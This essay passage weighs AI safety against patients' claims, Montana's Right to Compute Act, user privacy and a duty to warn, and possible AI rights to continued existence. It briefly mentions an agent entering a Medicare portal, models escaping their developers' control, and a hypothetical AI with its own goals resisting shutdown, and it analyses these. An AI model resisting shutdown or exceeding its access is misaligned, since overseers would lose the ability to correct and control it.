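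At the least, the government owes these patients a test that takes no longer than the danger warrants. If the system spent four of the six months in a queue because the government had hired too few testers, the families of those who died in those months would have a strong complaint. A patient who is certain to die without the system might also claim the right to try it early, as some patients do with experimental drugs. If the delay was reasonable and could not safely be shortened, the government owes the families an honest explanation. Under Nozick's rule that prohibitions require compensation, it might also owe them money, though it would seldom know which patients to count.

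Early access depends on the patient's consent, but she can consent only to risks to herself. If the system that might cure her is a frontier model that could also escape its developer's control, it endangers people who have not consented. A patient who needs a kidney has no claim to a stranger's, even if she will certainly die without it. It would be odd if a patient who needs a cure had a claim to have a company seriously risk a stranger's life. Her need is a good reason to pay for faster testing, or to build a narrower system that can read scans and do little else.

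Someone who dies because nobody has yet invented the AI system that would have saved her has an even weaker complaint, because no particular researcher owed her the invention.

### The liberty to compute

People who build or use AI can argue that their computers belong to them and that the government needs a good reason to interfere, without having to show that the AI benefits anyone. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) was the first American state law to adopt this position. It treats the private ownership and use of "computational resources" as part of the state constitution's protection of property and free expression. The term is broad enough to include both a pocket calculator and a data centre. Any state or local measure that restricts the lawful use of these resources must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest".

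MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) explains that this standard, which American lawyers call strict scrutiny, puts the burden of proof on the government and is very hard to meet. Courts generally reserve it for rights like freedom of speech. In Hohfeld's terms, the Act gives computer owners an immunity against Montana's officials. The Act doesn't protect them from Congress, and a later Montana legislature could repeal it, unless judges decide that the state constitution already contained the right.

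The Act also has a section on AI that controls critical infrastructure, such as a power plant or a water system. The bill as introduced in the Montana Legislature would have required the operator to be able to disable the AI and return the facility to human control within a reasonable time. The operator would also have had to review its risk management policy every year and test it, including a plan for running the facility without the AI. Legislators removed the shutdown requirement. The enacted text requires the operator only to develop a reasonable risk management policy "after deploying the system" and to consider a recognised standard in that policy. The section sets no deadline and doesn't require the operator to show the policy to anyone.

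Even this duty applies only if the AI makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", which the Act doesn't define. A company could therefore let an AI system run a Montana power plant with no way to take back control and still comply with the Act, although federal rules might forbid it.

The liberty is reasonable. Somebody who trains a small model on a laptop to sort her photographs endangers nobody, and an official who wants to stop her should have to explain why. The liberty does not include permission to endanger other people, because the Act covers only lawful purposes and preventing a catastrophe would surely count as a compelling interest.

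The Act conflicts with safety because it puts the burden of proof on the government. It lists tests and permits among the government actions that can restrict computing. If Montana wanted companies to test frontier models before running them in the state, it would have to show that the tests were necessary, which may be impossible before somebody has tested the models. A precautionary rule would instead make the company show that its model was safe enough. Montana's rule is better for laptops, but for a frontier model it gives the benefit of the doubt to the company that creates the danger and knows most about it. According to the Mackinac Center's *Right to compute moves forward in other states*, Ohio, New Hampshire and South Carolina were considering right-to-compute bills in 2026.

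### Privacy and the duty to warn

A company can find out what its AI is doing only by recording it, and the records often contain what users asked for and why. If an agent answers a researcher's letters, its logs will also contain many letters from the people who wrote to the researcher.

Monitoring and privacy hardly conflict when a system misbehaves inside the company. OpenAI could have watched the agent that got into the Medicare portal as closely as it liked without reading any customer's conversations. Closer monitoring would even have protected privacy, because an agent inside a health system may come across medical records. The conflict becomes serious once the public is using a system, especially when the danger comes from a user.

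American courts seldom hold anyone liable for failing to prevent another person's violence, but they have made an exception for therapists. Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his doctors that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. They notified the campus police, who released him after he promised to stay away from her, and he later killed her. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist must take reasonable care to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens, even though this means breaking the patient's confidence. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior 2026) reports that 29 states now impose such a duty, while another 17 only permit therapists to disclose a threat.

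Lior asks whether AI companies should have a similar duty. In June 2025 OpenAI suspended the ChatGPT account of a user in British Columbia after its software flagged her conversations and its staff reviewed them. The company considered telling the police but decided against it because it had no evidence of an immediate risk of severe physical harm to others. In February 2026 the user, who was 18, killed eight people and herself in Tumbler Ridge.

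Lior favours a narrow duty to warn or protect, limited to conversations that automated systems flag as dangerous. She accepts that violence is very hard to predict, even for trained therapists, and that a company with millions of users would make many mistakes. For example, a chatbot might have 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning a killing. Software that catches 99 of the 100, and wrongly flags only one innocent user in 1,000, would still flag about 100,000 innocent people, roughly a thousand for every would-be killer. Somebody at the company would read what each of these innocent people wrote.

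In *Tarasoff* the patient had also named his victim. Many users who write about violence name nobody, so it is unclear whom the company should warn or who holds the claim. A duty that depends on what a company knows also gives the company a reason to know less. Lior thinks courts would reject deliberate ignorance as a defense, though a company that made its software slightly less sensitive would be hard to catch.

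She also suggests that the duty would be easier to impose on AI companies than on therapists, because norms of confidentiality are weaker for software. She describes the law fairly, but weak legal protection is poor evidence that people's moral claim to privacy is weak. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and debts, and many would be horrified to learn that an employee had read it all. That claim is strong but not absolute. Shany allows states to restrict privacy for good reasons, but he demands especially strong justification for surveillance and would ban its most intrusive forms.

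### The possible claims of AI systems

If an AI system could have rights, switching it off might wrong it. Alexander and Simon don't think today's language models qualify for rights, but they ask what the law should do if somebody builds a system that does. They think such a system might have to reason, govern itself, remain the same individual over time, reliably keep its promises and act morally, and perhaps have feelings. They suppose that it would have a right to continued existence, comparable to a human being's right to life.

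Their argument that an off-switch is compatible with this right goes as follows:

1. Suspending a system preserves its weights and its current state, so the system continues to exist.
2. Suspension therefore restricts only its liberty to be active in the world.
3. The law often restricts the liberty of people who are dangerous through no fault of their own, for instance by quarantine or compulsory psychiatric care, provided that it follows a fair procedure.
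4. So it may do the same to a dangerous AI system.

Permanent deletion is harder to justify, because the law should use the least restrictive means that will work. If a pause protects people just as well, the state may not delete the system. A trusted monitoring system, which would not itself be a person, would immediately pause the dangerous system. A board of humans and AI persons would then hear the case, with a representative speaking for the paused system. The board would review the case at intervals.

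Alexander and Simon say that a suspended system doesn't suffer and gives up no future opportunities. The second claim seems hasty, since a system that wakes after thirty years may find that everyone it worked with has died. They partly acknowledge another problem when they accept that a suspension that becomes permanent is equivalent to deletion. If nobody ever finds out how to make a certain system safe, the state will have to keep it switched off for good, which amounts to deleting it. The state might still be justified, but it would then be overriding the system's right to exist, and could no longer defend its decision by distinguishing pausing from deleting.

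The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, opposes any rights for AI. Future of Citizenship's *Thanks to Rights-Balancing, We Don't Need to Choose* quotes his warning that such rights would eventually mean "we're not allowed to shut them down", and replies that people have rights and governments still put them in jail. The reply is legally sound, but Bengio could answer that the danger is practical. Officials who fear a lawsuit may hesitate, and a few hours might matter with a system that can copy itself. Holding the hearing after the suspension removes much of this worry, but only if officials remember during the emergency that the law supports them.

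Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that giving AI systems some rights would make humans safer. Their argument concerns future systems that match human abilities and pursue goals that people don't share. Under current law, such a system would be its developer's property. The developer would have reason to switch it off and replace it with a more obedient one, and the system would have reason to prevent this.

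Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace. Suppose each side gets 3 points if both keep the peace and 1 point if both attack, while a side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 4 and leaves it with 0. Attacking then always pays one point more. Now let the two sides trade, and suppose that trade is worth another 5 points to each for as long as both keep the peace. Peace is now worth 8 to each side, and neither would give that up for the 4 it could get by attacking. (A side that *expected* an attack would still do better to strike first, so trade makes peace possible without guaranteeing it.)

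For this reason, Salib and Goldstein would let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them. They doubt that a right not to be shut down would help by itself, because it would benefit AI systems only at humans' expense, and humans can't credibly promise to keep respecting it as AI systems become more capable. Alexander and Simon disagree. They think a system would accept suspension more readily if the law guaranteed its survival, and they point out that Anthropic has already promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. But the company might go bankrupt, so a system with a great deal to lose would probably not find that promise very reassuring.

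Defenders of the freedom view will also see a drawback to trading rights, because an AI system that owns property can become rich, and a rich system that humans can't easily correct has power over them. Salib and Goldstein expect humans to have something to sell for longer than many people think, because even a system that is better at everything gains by leaving some work to others. They accept that catastrophic conflict could still happen.

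For now, the conflict between AI rights and human safety is hypothetical, because no existing system has such rights under Alexander and Simon's criteria. The conflict would also be narrower than Bengio fears, since a system that couldn't learn to act morally probably wouldn't count as a person. But someone would have to distinguish a system that acts morally from one that only appears to, and nobody can yet do that reliably.

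### Weighing rights or ranking them

Courts often settle conflicts like these with a proportionality test. In Shany's version, a restriction on a right must have a basis in law and a legitimate aim, and it must be necessary for that aim and proportionate to it. A simpler method would always give safety priority. The two methods give different results for the Tumbler Ridge case.

If safety always took priority, OpenAI would have had to report the user in June 2025, because a report might have saved lives and only her privacy counted against it. That looks right, at least in hindsight, but the same rule would require a company to report all 100,000 innocent people in the example above and have its staff read everybody else's conversations in case the software had missed someone. Each step might make a killing slightly less likely, and no loss of privacy could outweigh that under the rule. The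 rule might not make people safer, either. Users who expected a visit from the police would stop confiding violent thoughts to a chatbot, so companies would lose those warnings, and a few of the visits would themselves end in violence. Sunstein's objection to a strong precautionary principle applies here too.

A proportionality test considers each measure separately. Reading everyone's conversations fails the test if automated flagging followed by human review would catch nearly as many killers. Reporting everyone the software flags also fails, because reviewers can remove most of the mistakes first. Once reviewers have read a conversation and found it alarming enough to close the account, the user has already lost much of her privacy, and a report affects only her. If one such report in twenty concerned a real killer, the police would question nineteen innocent people for each killing they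 had a chance to prevent. That seems proportionate, and OpenAI's requirement of an *immediate* risk would then be too strict. If only one in 10,000 did, the requirement would look much more reasonable.

The test therefore depends on figures that may not exist, which is the best argument for a fixed priority. Suppose a user asks for help with a virus that could kill millions, and nobody can estimate the chance that she means it. If the company had to prove that a report was necessary, it could not report her. A mistaken report would probably do no worse than put one person through a frightening interview, so in this case the potential victims should get the benefit of the doubt.

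Proportionality requires a restriction to have a basis in law, whatever the figures are. OpenAI's threshold for calling the police had none. The company set and applied the threshold itself, and neither its users nor the people of Tumbler Ridge had any say in setting it.
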